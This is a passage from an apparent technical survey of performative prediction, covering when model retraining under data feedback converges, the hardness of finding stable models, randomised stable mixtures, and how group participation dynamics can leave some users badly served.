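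In another of their tests, making clients' sensitivities unequal while keeping the averages fixed had only a minor effect. This appears to contradict Jin and colleagues' result, which also came from an experiment with a fixed average. The difference may come from the tenfold amplification in Jin and colleagues' experiment, which turned modest differences in sensitivity into huge differences in data. The average determines whether the theorem guarantees convergence, but the spread of sensitivities can still affect how fast convergence happens.

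### When participation itself depends on the model

The four frameworks make different assumptions about clients, but each fixes how much a client counts.

| Framework | What a client's data respond to | Client's weight | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The client's current copy of the model | Fixed share of the data | Everyone, a random draw, or the first to reply |
| Li and colleagues | The model of the client's own agent | Equal | Every agent, through its neighbours |
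| Zheng and colleagues | The client's current copy, apart from contaminated data | Fixed share of the data | A subset that the server selects |
| Qian and colleagues | The outer choice at one level, the fitted model at the other | Fixed priority | A random draw |

A random draw changes who takes part from round to round, but the draw does not depend on the model. That independence fails if a bank stays away because the last model was useless to it, or if the server uses only the first replies and dissatisfied banks reply late.

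Jin and colleagues open with the example of speakers who stop using speech recognition software that misunderstands their accents. A client's distribution map can include these departures if that client serves speakers of every accent. But if each client serves speakers of only one accent, the departures change the clients' weights, and the theorem no longer applies.

Zheng and colleagues model something close to this inside a single client. In one of their simulations, the client is a distributor whose data come from two groups of retailers, and the group with the larger prediction error contributes less. With errors $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the first group's share is $(\ell_2 + c_0)/(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + 2c_0)$ for some constant $c_0$. If the errors are 1 and 3 and $c_0 = 1$, the first group supplies two thirds of the data. The distributor's weight among the clients doesn't change.

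The effect of changing weights isn't hard to bound. Let client $i$'s weight be $w_i(\theta)$, and compare two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The share of weight that moves between clients is

$$s = \tfrac12\sum_i \lvert w_i(\theta) - w_i(\theta')\rvert$$

Suppose first that each client's own distribution stays the same. To turn one pool into the other, leave in place all the weight that clients keep. Only the share $s$ has to move, from clients that lost weight to clients that gained it. If $\Delta$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between any two clients' distributions, the pool moves by at most $s\Delta$. Adding the clients' own reactions gives

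$$\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \bar\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert + s\,\Delta$$

If at most a share $c$ of the weight moves per unit of change in the model, the pool's sensitivity is at most $\bar\varepsilon + c\Delta$. Retraining is then sure to converge when

$$\bar\varepsilon + c\,\Delta < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\bar\varepsilon$ has to be the largest weighted average that can occur, since the weights now vary.

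When clients have identical data, $\Delta$ is zero and it doesn't matter who takes part. When one of 25 equally weighted clients leaves, 4% of the weight moves, so the pool shifts by at most 4% of $\Delta$. The danger comes from clients that have unusual data and whose participation depends strongly on the model.

For example, suppose North and South want to estimate the average loss per fraud case. North's losses average $2,000 and South's average $10,000, with the same spread around the average. Neither bank's data respond to the model, so $\bar\varepsilon = 0$. With equal weights, the correct estimate is $6,000. Now suppose South's weight rises by 0.10 for every $1,000 the estimate moves towards South's average, and falls by 0.10 for every $1,000 it moves away. Then $c\Delta = 0.10 \times 8 = 0.8$. An estimate that starts at $5,500 goes to $5,600, then $5,680, and converges to $6,000.

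If South's weight changes by 0.15 instead, $c\Delta$ is 1.2. The estimate goes from $5,500 to $5,400 to $5,280, and South's weight keeps falling. By the twelfth round, South contributes nothing and the estimate is $2,000. If the loop had started slightly above $6,000, North would have stopped contributing and the estimate would have ended at $10,000. Testing each bank's data separately would have shown no feedback.

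Differences in reactivity also become more dangerous when the weights change with the model. In the group of five banks, the stable model was 41.7, and the fifth bank's data averaged about 117 more than the others'. This gap did not harm convergence when the weights were fixed. But if the fifth bank's weight rose by more than about 0.2 percentage points for each unit increase in the estimate, retraining would move the estimate away from 41.7 after any small disturbance. If its weight fell slightly as the estimate rose, the loop would become more stable.

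The weights in Vijayan and Low's framework also depend on the model. A bank whose cases the model predicts well gains weight, and the next model then fits those cases even better, much as in the example of North and South. If a bank quits outright once its loss passes some cutoff, its weight jumps, so no finite $c$ exists and the bound can't guarantee that retraining will settle.

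## What happens when no single model is stable?

Retraining can settle only if a stable model exists, and sometimes none does. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a simple example in 2020. The model is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $(z-\theta)^2$. Every outcome $z$ is 1 when $\theta$ is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. If the pool is all ones, the best fit is 1. Deploying 1 produces zeros, for which the best fit is 0, and deploying 0 produces ones again, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The two-type loop with $k=-1$ also alternated, but it had a stable estimate that retraining never reached, whereas this example has none.

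No model is stable in this example because the distribution map jumps at one half. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that at least one stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters have a bounded range, and the distribution map has finite sensitivity, however large.

### Cutoffs in sharing

A bank that contributes only while the model meets some cutoff creates this kind of jump. Suppose the model estimates what fraction of flagged transactions are fraud. Most banks always share, sending a total of 200 fraud cases and 800 honest ones each month. Another bank, South, has 1,000 more fraud cases but sends them only while the estimate is at most 0.5, because above that level the model blocks too many of its honest customers. Fraud makes up 60% of the pool with South's cases and 20% without them. An estimate of 0.6 therefore drives South away, and the next estimate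 is 0.2, which brings South back and returns the estimate to 0.6. No other estimate can be stable either, because retraining always produces 0.2 or 0.6.

Not every cutoff has this effect. Suppose each bank $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$ and fixed data, and judges the model by the learner's own loss on those data, $L_i(\theta)$. It stays away whenever this loss exceeds its cutoff $c_i$. Then consider the total

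$$\Phi(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \min\big(L_i(\theta),\, c_i\big)$$

Refitting lowers the total loss of the banks that are still sharing, and a bank that has left adds at most its cutoff to $\Phi$. So $\Phi$ falls with every refit that changes the model, assuming each pool has one best fit. There are finitely many combinations of banks, so retraining has to stop at a stable model unless every bank leaves first. South causes a cycle because it cares about false alarms while the learner minimises squared error.

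Suppose instead that South responds gradually, and its chance of contributing falls steadily from 1 at an estimate of 0.49 to 0 at 0.51. If every month counts equally, there is now a stable estimate at about 0.495, where South contributes 74% of the time. Ordinary retraining would still miss it, because the sensitivity in that range is 20. But the learner could find it by bisection, repeatedly deploying a value, checking whether the refit is higher or lower, and halving the range. This works because a single number can only be too high or too low, whereas a model with many parameters can be wrong in many directions at once.

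### Why a single stable model is hard to find

Bisection probably has no efficient equivalent for models with many parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once $\rho = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, where the contraction guarantee ends.

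PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. Its defining problem is set in a huge network of separate lines and loops, where a short program gives the neighbours of any point. The task is to start from one end of a line and find another end. Another end must exist because the line is finite, but the line may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A problem is "complete" for the class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

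The best-known problem in PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) explain in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that Nash proved in 1951 that every game has one, but his proof gives no way to find it, and no known algorithm does so in polynomial time. More recent evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. In *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) list several assumptions, including some about lattice problems, that would each imply this hardness.

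The hardness proof uses a very plain kind of learning problem. With squared loss and data that are a single point $g(\theta)$, the best fit is $g(\theta)$ itself, so a stable model is a fixed point of $g$, a value that $g$ leaves unchanged. Now take some function $T$ whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

$$g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\, T(\theta)$$

This $g$ has the same fixed points as $T$, but each refit moves the model only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $T(\theta)$. A small $\lambda$ brings the sensitivity close to 1 without making a fixed point any easier to find. However, an error of $\epsilon$ in the fixed point of $g$ corresponds to an error of $\epsilon/\lambda$ in that of $T$, so a smaller $\lambda$ requires a more precise solution for $g$ to get the same accuracy for $T$. With Anagnostides and colleagues' constants and a tolerance of 0.001, the problem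 is hard at a $\rho$ of no more than 1.07, even when the data respond linearly to the model.

They also prove, without any unproven assumption, that a learner that can only deploy models and look at the refits may need a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. An efficient method still works for $\rho$ slightly above 1, but this range shrinks with the fourth power of the tolerance.

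These are all worst-case results. The hard instances encode difficult games, and nobody has shown that banks' sharing decisions ever resemble them. For a particular group of banks, a stable model might exist and be easy to find, but the learner has no guarantee of this.

### Choosing at random among past models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by giving up on a single model. A mixture $\mu$, which picks a model at random for each deployment, is $\epsilon$-stable if

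$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(\theta;z) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(\theta';z) + \epsilon$$

As in the definition of a stable model, the rival $\theta'$ is evaluated on data that it didn't induce. In South's case, a learner could deploy 0.5 three quarters of the time and a value just above 0.5 the rest. South then contributes in three months out of four. Fraud averages 50% of the pool, so no fixed estimate does noticeably better than this mix.

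To find such mixtures in general, Farina and Perdomo use the idea of regret from online learning. Suppose a learner picks a model each round and then sees an example. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\theta_t; z_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\theta; z_t)$$

A no-regret algorithm's average regret, $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$, tends to zero for any sequence of examples, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing the model. Retraining on only the latest data isn't no-regret, because in the threshold example its loss is 1 every round, while the loss of a constant $\tfrac12$ would be only $\tfrac14$. Refitting to all past data does much better. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, and the average regret is 0.19 after 10 rounds and 0.003 after 1,000.

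Farina and Perdomo prove that the uniform mixture over the models produced by any deterministic no-regret algorithm is $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$-stable, in expectation over the sampled data. The loss must be bounded, but the distribution map can be arbitrary.

The proof is short. Fix a rival $\theta'$. The mixture's expected disadvantage against it is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(\theta_t;z)-\ell(\theta';z)\big]$$

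The learner observes only one example $z_t$ per round, so it sees a noisy version of each term rather than these expectations. Because it chose $\theta_t$ before $z_t$ was drawn, the noise in round $t$ has mean zero given everything that happened earlier. Such errors form a martingale difference sequence. Like a gambler's winnings from fair bets, their expected sum is zero however the stakes vary. In expectation, this leaves only the average disadvantage on the observed examples, which is at most $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$. No step compares the data under one model with the data under another, so the argument holds even if the data change abruptly between models.

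Known regret bounds then give the rates. Here $M$ is the largest possible gradient, $W$ is the width of the parameters' range, and $d$ is the number of parameters.

| Loss | Algorithm | Stability gap after $T$ rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent, steps shrinking like $1/\sqrt{t}$ | $\dfrac{3MW}{2\sqrt{T}}$ |
| $\gamma$-strongly convex | Gradient descent with steps $1/(\gamma t)$, or refitting to all past data | $\dfrac{M^2(1+\log T)}{2\gamma T}$ |
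| Squared or log loss, without a penalty | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | Order $\dfrac{d\log T}{T}$ |

In the threshold example, where $M=\gamma=2$ and $W=1$, the convex bound reaches 0.01 after 90,000 rounds and the strongly convex one after 764. All of these bounds hold on average over the random examples. Farina and Perdomo's bound for a single run holds with high probability, but it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$, even for strongly convex losses.

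The theorem assumes nothing about participants, but it requires a no-regret algorithm for the loss, and there may be none for non-convex losses. A later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a non-convex example in which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

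### Several learners, and participants who remember

The same proof works when several learners affect each other's data. For instance, two groups of banks might train separate fraud detectors, with some banks belonging to both groups and deciding what to send to each. Farina and Perdomo show that if every learner runs a no-regret algorithm on its own losses, the joint record of their models is a stable mixture, in the sense that no learner would gain by switching alone to a fixed model. The learners have to draw their models from the same past round, because the guarantee covers the combinations that occurred. An earlier condition for convergence, which this result does not need, required the squares of the learners' $\rho$ values to add up to less than 1. Sixteen learners with a $\rho$ of 0.25 each would fail it.

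Participants with learned policies, such as Vijayan and Low's banks, require the other extension, in which the data depend on every model deployed so far. The proof still holds, because it only requires the learner to choose its model before the new examples arrive. But it shows only that the sequence of deployed models is stable, not that a later random choice among them would be. With a fixed distribution map, the learner can stop the algorithm after $T$ rounds and keep drawing models from the mixture. If banks remember earlier models, though, redeploying one may not bring back the old data, so the learner has to keep running the algorithm.

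Regret also leaves out data that the learner could have had. Suppose South leaves for good the first time the estimate exceeds 0.5. A learner that refits to all past data starts with a pool of 60% fraud and deploys 0.6, so South leaves. Every later pool has 20% fraud, and the estimate drifts down to 0.2. The average regret goes to zero, so this counts as a stable sequence. If the learner had held its estimate at 0.5, South would have stayed, and the estimate would differ from the full pool's fraud rate by 0.1 instead of 0.4.

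### How many deployments does it take?

With one new model a week, the 764 rounds in the threshold example would take almost 15 years. In many organisations, data are plentiful but releasing a model is slow and expensive, so Farina and Perdomo count deployments in their later paper. For convex losses, they find an $\epsilon$-stable mixture with about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ deployments, up to smaller logarithmic factors, again for any distribution map.

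Their algorithm generalises bisection. The learner deploys a model near the centre of the remaining range, collects a batch of data and averages the gradients. The average shows which direction lowers the loss on those data, and the learner discards the part of the range in the opposite direction. It repeats this until the remaining range is tiny. By then, for every possible rival, at least one deployed model does about as well as the rival on the data that the deployed model induced. By the minimax theorem, a standard result on two-player games, there is then a single set of weights on the deployed models that works against all rivals at once. The learner can calculate these weights from its records, without deploying any more models.

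For South's cutoff, the method deploys 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and its tenth model is about 0.501. If the pools are large enough to measure the fraud rate accurately, putting three quarters of the weight on 0.5 and a quarter on 0.501 gives a gap of about 0.00015. The bound for refitting to all past data guarantees a gap that small only after around 82,000 rounds.

At high accuracy, when $\epsilon$ is below roughly $1/d$, no method can do much better in the worst case. Farina and Perdomo prove this by encoding an arbitrary convex function in the distribution map, so that each deployment reveals only the function's value and slope at one point. Finding a stable mixture then amounts to minimising the function, and earlier work had established how many such queries that takes.

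How many deployments the new method saves depends heavily on the size of the model. Leaving out constants, it needs about 46 deployments to reach a gap of 0.01 for a fraud model with 10 parameters, compared with 10,000 for gradient descent. With a million parameters, $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ is 4.6 million, so gradient descent needs fewer deployments. The new method also needs a fairly large batch at each deployment, of order $1/\epsilon^2$ examples for convex losses and $1/\epsilon$ for strongly convex ones. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether the method extends to several learners or to participants who remember.

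### When a mixture collapses into one model

A learner would usually rather deploy one model than a random mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo prove that, under the conditions of the contraction theorem and even at exactly $\rho = 1$, the learner can average the mixture's parameters to get a single model that is as close to stable as the mixture. This can be much faster than retraining when $\rho$ is just below 1. At $\rho = 0.999$, for example, retraining may take about 6,900 rounds to get 1,000 times closer to the stable model, whereas the number of deployments needed for the mixture doesn't depend on $\rho$.

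The result requires a stricter kind of stability, which their algorithm provides. They call it EVI-stability, after the "expected variational inequality" that defines it:

$$\max_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\nabla\ell(\theta;z)\big)^{\top}(\theta-\theta')\Big] \le \epsilon$$

For a convex loss, this gradient expression is never smaller than the difference in losses, so an EVI-stable mixture is also stable in the ordinary sense. The reverse is false, as one of their counterexamples shows. The outcome is always $\tfrac23\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so under squared loss the contraction condition holds and the only stable model is 0. Yet a mixture that deploys 0 a quarter of the time and 1 three quarters of the time is exactly stable in the ordinary sense. The outcomes it induces average 0.5, so the best constant model for them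 is 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, the same as the mixture's. The mixture's mean, 0.75, is not stable, because deploying it induces an outcome of 0.5.

Averaging also fails when the data jump. The mean of South's mixture is slightly above 0.5, so South would withdraw and the next refit would give 0.2.

### What a stable mixture does not guarantee

Stability doesn't imply a low loss, even on the data that participants share. Farina and Perdomo point to worst cases in which a stable solution has the highest loss of any model when each is measured on the data it induces. For example, suppose a model predicts a constant $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the outcomes it induces always average zero but have a variance of $2-2\theta^2$. Under squared loss, every refit returns 0, so 0 is stable. The loss on induced data is $2-\theta^2$, which is highest at 0.

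The guarantee also does not cover anyone whose cases never reach the learner. The definition compares the mixture with rival models only on the data that the mixture brings in. In South's case, 60% of all flagged transactions are fraud, but the stable mixture stays near 0.5. If another bank never shared anything, its cases would affect neither side of the inequality, and the mixture could be stable however badly it served that bank.

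The last model in the sequence needn't be stable either. In the threshold example, refitting to all past data returns exactly $\tfrac12$ every other round. A learner that stopped on one of those rounds and kept the model would then receive only ones. Its loss would be $\tfrac14$ per case, while refitting would reduce the loss to zero. Running more rounds doesn't help, because the guarantee applies to the collection of models as a whole.

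So the learner has to keep randomising, and participants have to respond to the model it draws. That is reasonable in Farina and Perdomo's school example, where each student reacts to a prediction from a single model. A bank might instead judge the service by its average over a year. South would then see an average estimate slightly above 0.5 and stay away every month, and the pool would contain 20% fraud whichever model the learner drew.

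## How can a loop that has settled still mislead the learner?

In the toy fraud example from the first section, retraining settled on an estimate of 20% fraud when the true figure was 50%, and the performatively optimal estimate was zero.

### How far apart are the three targets?

When the data respond weakly to the model, stable and optimal models can't be far apart. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that if the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex and changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of change in an example, then

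$$\lVert\theta_O-\theta_S\rVert \le \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

To see why, let $d$ be the distance between the two models. On the data that $\theta_S$ induces, $\theta_S$ is the best fit, so the loss of $\theta_O$ is at least $\gamma d^2/2$ higher than that of $\theta_S$. Switching to the data that $\theta_O$ induces can lower the loss of $\theta_O$ by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. This reduction must be at least as large as the gap, because $\theta_O$ has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it induces. So $\gamma d^2/2 \le L_z\varepsilon d$, which gives the bound.

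In the fraud example, $\gamma = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $L_z = 1$, so the two models can differ by at most 0.5. They differ by 0.2. Estimates can only range from 0 to 0.8, so the bound rules out very little.

The bound on the distance between the settled model and the best one can also be too loose to rule out any model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the outcome is proportional to the deployed model. Suppose the outcome $z$ is $0.75\theta$, the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$, and $\theta$ lies between −10 and 10. Each refit multiplies the model by 0.75, so retraining converges to 0. But a model's loss on the data it induces is $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at 0, so 0 is the worst model available. The bound allows the best model to be up to 15 away from 0, and every available model is within 10.

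Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner should minimise the loss on induced data directly. Under selective sharing, this can be worse than plain retraining, because steering the data lowers that loss as well as fitting them does. *Performative Power* (2022) separates the two effects. If the current model is $\phi$ and the learner considers switching to $\theta$, then

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

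The first term measures how well the new model fits the existing data, and the bracket measures the effect of steering the data. In the fraud example, moving from the stable estimate of 0.2 to zero raises the loss on the existing data from 0.16 to 0.20. But the banks then withhold more fraud, so its share of the pool falls from 20% to 10%. This lowers the loss by 0.10, to 0.10, because some of the cases that the model gets wrong have left the data. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) raises a similar concern that such a learner may induce people to behave in ways that make them easy to classify.

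The formulas alone don't show which target is right. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on a feature and on the published forecast. With one choice of constants, the best slope for the forecast without feedback is 0.20, while the stable model has a slope of 0.25 and the optimal model 0.33. If the forecast changes the coin's bias, 0.33 gives the lowest loss. If the forecast only changes which tosses people report, the correct slope is still 0.20, and the "optimal" model is further from it than the stable one.

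The distance from the stable model to the best model for the global distribution has a bound of its own. Suppose the learner deployed that best model, $\theta_G$, and let $b = \mathcal{W}(\mathcal{D}(\theta_G), G)$ be the distance that would remain between the pooled data and the global distribution. The steps of the contraction proof then give

$$\lVert\theta_S-\theta_G\rVert \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{b}{1-\rho}$$

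for $\rho < 1$. In the fraud example, the correct estimate of 50% brings in a pool with 35% fraud, so $b$ is 0.15. Feedback with $\rho = 0.5$ doubles this to 0.3, which is exactly the error of the stable model. With $\rho = 0.95$, feedback could multiply the original bias by 20.

A settled loop doesn't have to mislead the learner. If participants share a fair sample whenever the model is right, $b$ is zero and the stable model is the best one for everybody. Hardt showed that suitable retraining can recover a signal even under strong feedback. But if banks always hold back half their fraud cases, the stable and optimal models are both wrong even without feedback.

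### When a badly served group leaves

The fraud example has only one number to estimate. When a model serves several groups, average loss can fall while one group does worse and worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this disparity amplification. In their model, users decide after each round whether to stay, and the chance of staying depends on the model's expected loss on their group. The expected number of users from group $k$ follows the equation

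$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's loss, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers per round, and $\nu$ is the retention function, the fraction of users who stay at a given loss. The group's weight in training is its share of all users, $\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$. A group with a high loss loses users, so its weight falls. The next model fits it less closely, and its loss rises again. For banks, $\lambda_k$ could be the number of forged invoices they share.

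A model can end up neglecting one group even when the groups start out equal. In one simulation, two groups each had 1,000 newcomers per round, and the first model was about equally accurate on both. Chance differences in accuracy then gave one group slightly more users. After 500 rounds, almost none of the samples came from the other group, and the model performed poorly on it.

Newcomers keep a group from vanishing completely in this model, but they don't stop its weight from falling. In that simulation, the fraction of users who left each round equalled the error rate, so a group with $b_k$ newcomers per round and a steady error rate $R$ settles at $b_k/R$ users. With equal numbers of newcomers, a group with a 1% error rate ends up 50 times the size of a group with a 50% error rate.

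Hashimoto and colleagues also work out when a balanced state, in which all $K$ groups have the same size and the same loss $R$, is unstable. For a strongly convex loss, it is enough that

$$\mathrm{eig}_{\max}\big(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^{\top}\big) > \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}$$

Here $\nabla L$ stacks the gradients of the groups' losses, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and $\mathrm{eig}_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left-hand side measures how much a refit can help one group at another's expense when the groups' weights change slightly. The right-hand side is small when retention changes a lot with small changes in loss, or when most users stay from one round to the next, so that an imbalance persists.

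Their simplest case has two groups, one whose value is always −1 and one whose value is always 1. The model estimates the average with squared loss, and $\nu(x) = e^{-x}$. At the balanced estimate of 0, both groups have a loss of 1. The left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. Near this balance, each round multiplies the difference in group sizes by $3/e$, or about 1.10, so a small imbalance doubles roughly every seven rounds. The estimate eventually moves to one group's value.

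The balance would be stable if users left more readily. With $\nu(x) = e^{-2x}$, a small imbalance shrinks by about a third each round, because about 86% of users are then newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups whatever the model does. Both groups would still have a loss of 1, so this would not be a good outcome. With absolute loss instead of squared loss, no retention function can make the balance stable, because the best estimate jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the sizes differ.

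*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a commercial music platform. It studied about 410 million interactions and counted users as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. The difference fits the retention model, although niche listeners may have had other reasons to leave.

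Shashidhar and colleagues also derive a threshold for the larger group's share of the population. Above it, the smaller group's participation starts to fall. The threshold moves as participation changes. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, the threshold began at 53%, and participation rose in both groups. It then dropped to 49%, and the second group left. A learner that checked only the early rounds would have seen both groups becoming more active.

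### Overspecialised learners

Users who leave one service often go to another. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, study a market with $m$ learners whose models are $\Theta = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)$. Each user $z$ has an inherent preference $\pi(z)$ for one learner, perhaps out of habit or brand loyalty. The user chooses a learner by the rule

$$M(z;\Theta) = \begin{cases}\pi(z) & \text{with probability } \tau\\ \arg\min_i \ell(z;\theta_i) & \text{with probability } 1-\tau\end{cases}$$

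A fraction $\tau$ of choices don't depend on the models. In the rest, the user chooses the model with the lowest loss on that user. Only the chosen learner receives the user's data, and it takes a gradient step on them.

Several learners that keep changing one another's data could easily cycle. These converge, because their steps all lower a single quantity, the potential function

$$f(\Theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{O}_i(\Theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta_i)]$$

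where $\mathcal{O}_i(\Theta)$ is the part of the population that learner $i$ observes. On average, a small gradient step lowers a learner's loss on its present users, and users who switch for quality lower their own loss. With suitably shrinking steps, parameters that stay bounded and some technical conditions, the models almost surely approach points where the gradient of $f$ is zero. But $f$ counts each learner's loss only on its own users. A learner could have a terrible model for everyone else without raising $f$ at all.

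Narang and colleagues prove that the gap between a settled learner's full-population risk and the lowest achievable risk can be arbitrarily large. When $\tau \ge \tfrac12$, so that inherent preference governs at least half of choices, for any $0 < \delta < \Gamma$ there is a market in which some model has a full-population risk of at most $\delta$, yet the learners converge to a unique outcome in which one of them has a full-population risk of at least $\Gamma$.

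The proof uses two groups of users and models with a single slope. For example, suppose 1% of users follow $y = 9x$ and prefer learner 1, while the other 99% follow $y = -x$ and prefer learner 2. The feature $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error.

| Model | Slope | Loss on its own users | Full-population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 9 | 0 | 99 |
| Learner 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
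| Best single model for everyone | −0.9 | – | 0.99 |

Learner 1 fits its own users exactly, so nothing in its data indicates a problem. The condition on $\tau$ ensures that the learners can't settle anywhere else. When loyal users make more than half of the choices, each group's own learner ends up with the better model for that group, so users who choose by quality pick the same learner as the loyal ones. The theorem includes $\tau = 1/2$, but one step of the proof works only for $\tau > 1/2$. When $\tau < 1/2$, there may be several resting points, and which one the learners reach depends on where they start.

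The trap is worse when the learner's user base is smaller. In this construction, learner 1's risk equals the best model's risk divided by the share of the population in learner 1's group, so it is 100 times the best model's risk for a group of 1%, but only twice that risk for a group of 50%. The theorem is therefore most worrying for a learner with a small and unusual set of users.

Experiments on real datasets with simulated choices found large gaps too. When five learners predicted employment from American census records with $\tau = 0.7$, one of them reached an accuracy of about 60% on the full population, roughly 18 percentage points below a model trained on everyone. Gaps also appeared at $\tau = 0.3$, outside the theorem's range, and with small neural networks. Narang and colleagues assigned preferences by clustering people with similar features, which may exaggerate how different real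 learners' users are. (A learner that also trained on other learners' predictions closed most of the gap.)

### The same market can serve everyone well

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, reach a much happier conclusion about a similar market. They divide the population into groups, where group $i$ makes up a fraction $s_i$ of the total and sends a share $a_{ij}$ of its participation to learner $j$. They then measure the total risk

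$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i\sum_j s_i\,a_{ij}\,R_i(\theta_j)$$

Groups move towards learners that serve them better, and learners improve their models for the users they have. Neither step can raise the total risk. In every stable outcome, each group uses a single learner, unless several learners serve that group perfectly. Adding a learner can also lower the total risk. If a learner that serves some group less than perfectly splits into two identical copies, the result is unstable, and a small disturbance moves the market to a lower total risk.

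The two papers measure different losses, so they reach different conclusions about whether specialisation is good. Dean and colleagues measure each group's loss under the models it uses, whereas Narang and colleagues measure each model's loss on the whole population. Hashimoto and colleagues' groups at −1 and 1 illustrate the difference if both are equally large in the global distribution.

| Outcome | Loss on the data a learner receives | Full-population risk of its model | How the groups fare |
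|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, estimate 0 | 1 | 1 | Both have a loss of 1 |
| One learner, estimate near 1 | Near 0 | Near 2 | One does well and the other mostly leaves |
| Two learners, estimates −1 and 1 | 0 | 2 for each model | Both have a loss of 0 |

The second and third outcomes look almost identical in a learner's own data, even though half the population has no suitable model in the second and everyone has a perfect model in the third. The overspecialised market in the earlier table also has a total risk of zero, which is ideal by Dean and colleagues' measure.

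The right measure for banks depends on how they use the models. If each bank can send card transactions to one provider and invoices to another, a card model trained without invoices may do no harm. If the learner is supposed to provide one common model for all fraud, or a bank has to rely on it when a new kind of case appears, the right measure is the full-population risk.

Even by total risk, the more lenient measure, a market can settle on a poor arrangement. In an example adapted from Dean and colleagues, two learners serve three groups that make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users and whose ideal models are 0, 1 and 5. The best arrangement puts the first two groups together at 0.5 and gives the third its own model, for a total risk of 0.225. In another stable arrangement, one learner serves the first group at 0 and the other serves the second and third at about 1.73. No group would gain by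 switching learners, but the total risk is 1.31, almost six times as high. Even when total risk is as low as possible, a small group's risk can be arbitrarily high. In a simulation with 50 groups, adding learners reduced the total risk but left some groups worse off.

### Fairness methods can unsettle the loop

Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example of extreme polarisation in which retraining converges to a stable model while one group disappears from the data altogether. The example doesn't show how common this outcome is. They also show that if a learner notices one group losing out and tries a standard fairness method, the method can go wrong in a loop.

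They then test two popular remedies. The first adds a penalty on the variance of the groups' losses. This variance may not be convex even when each group's loss is, and in their example a moderate penalty makes the learner's objective curve downwards in places. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, and in one of their experiments the loop fails to settle.

The second is robust optimisation, which trains on an unfavourable reweighting of the data. In their example, one group has the value 1, the other has −1, and the group closer to the estimate grows. The learner gives extra weight to whichever group the last model served worse. When that is the group at 1, the estimate moves to 0.2. The group at −1 is then worse off, so the next estimate is −0.2, and the estimate alternates between these two values forever.

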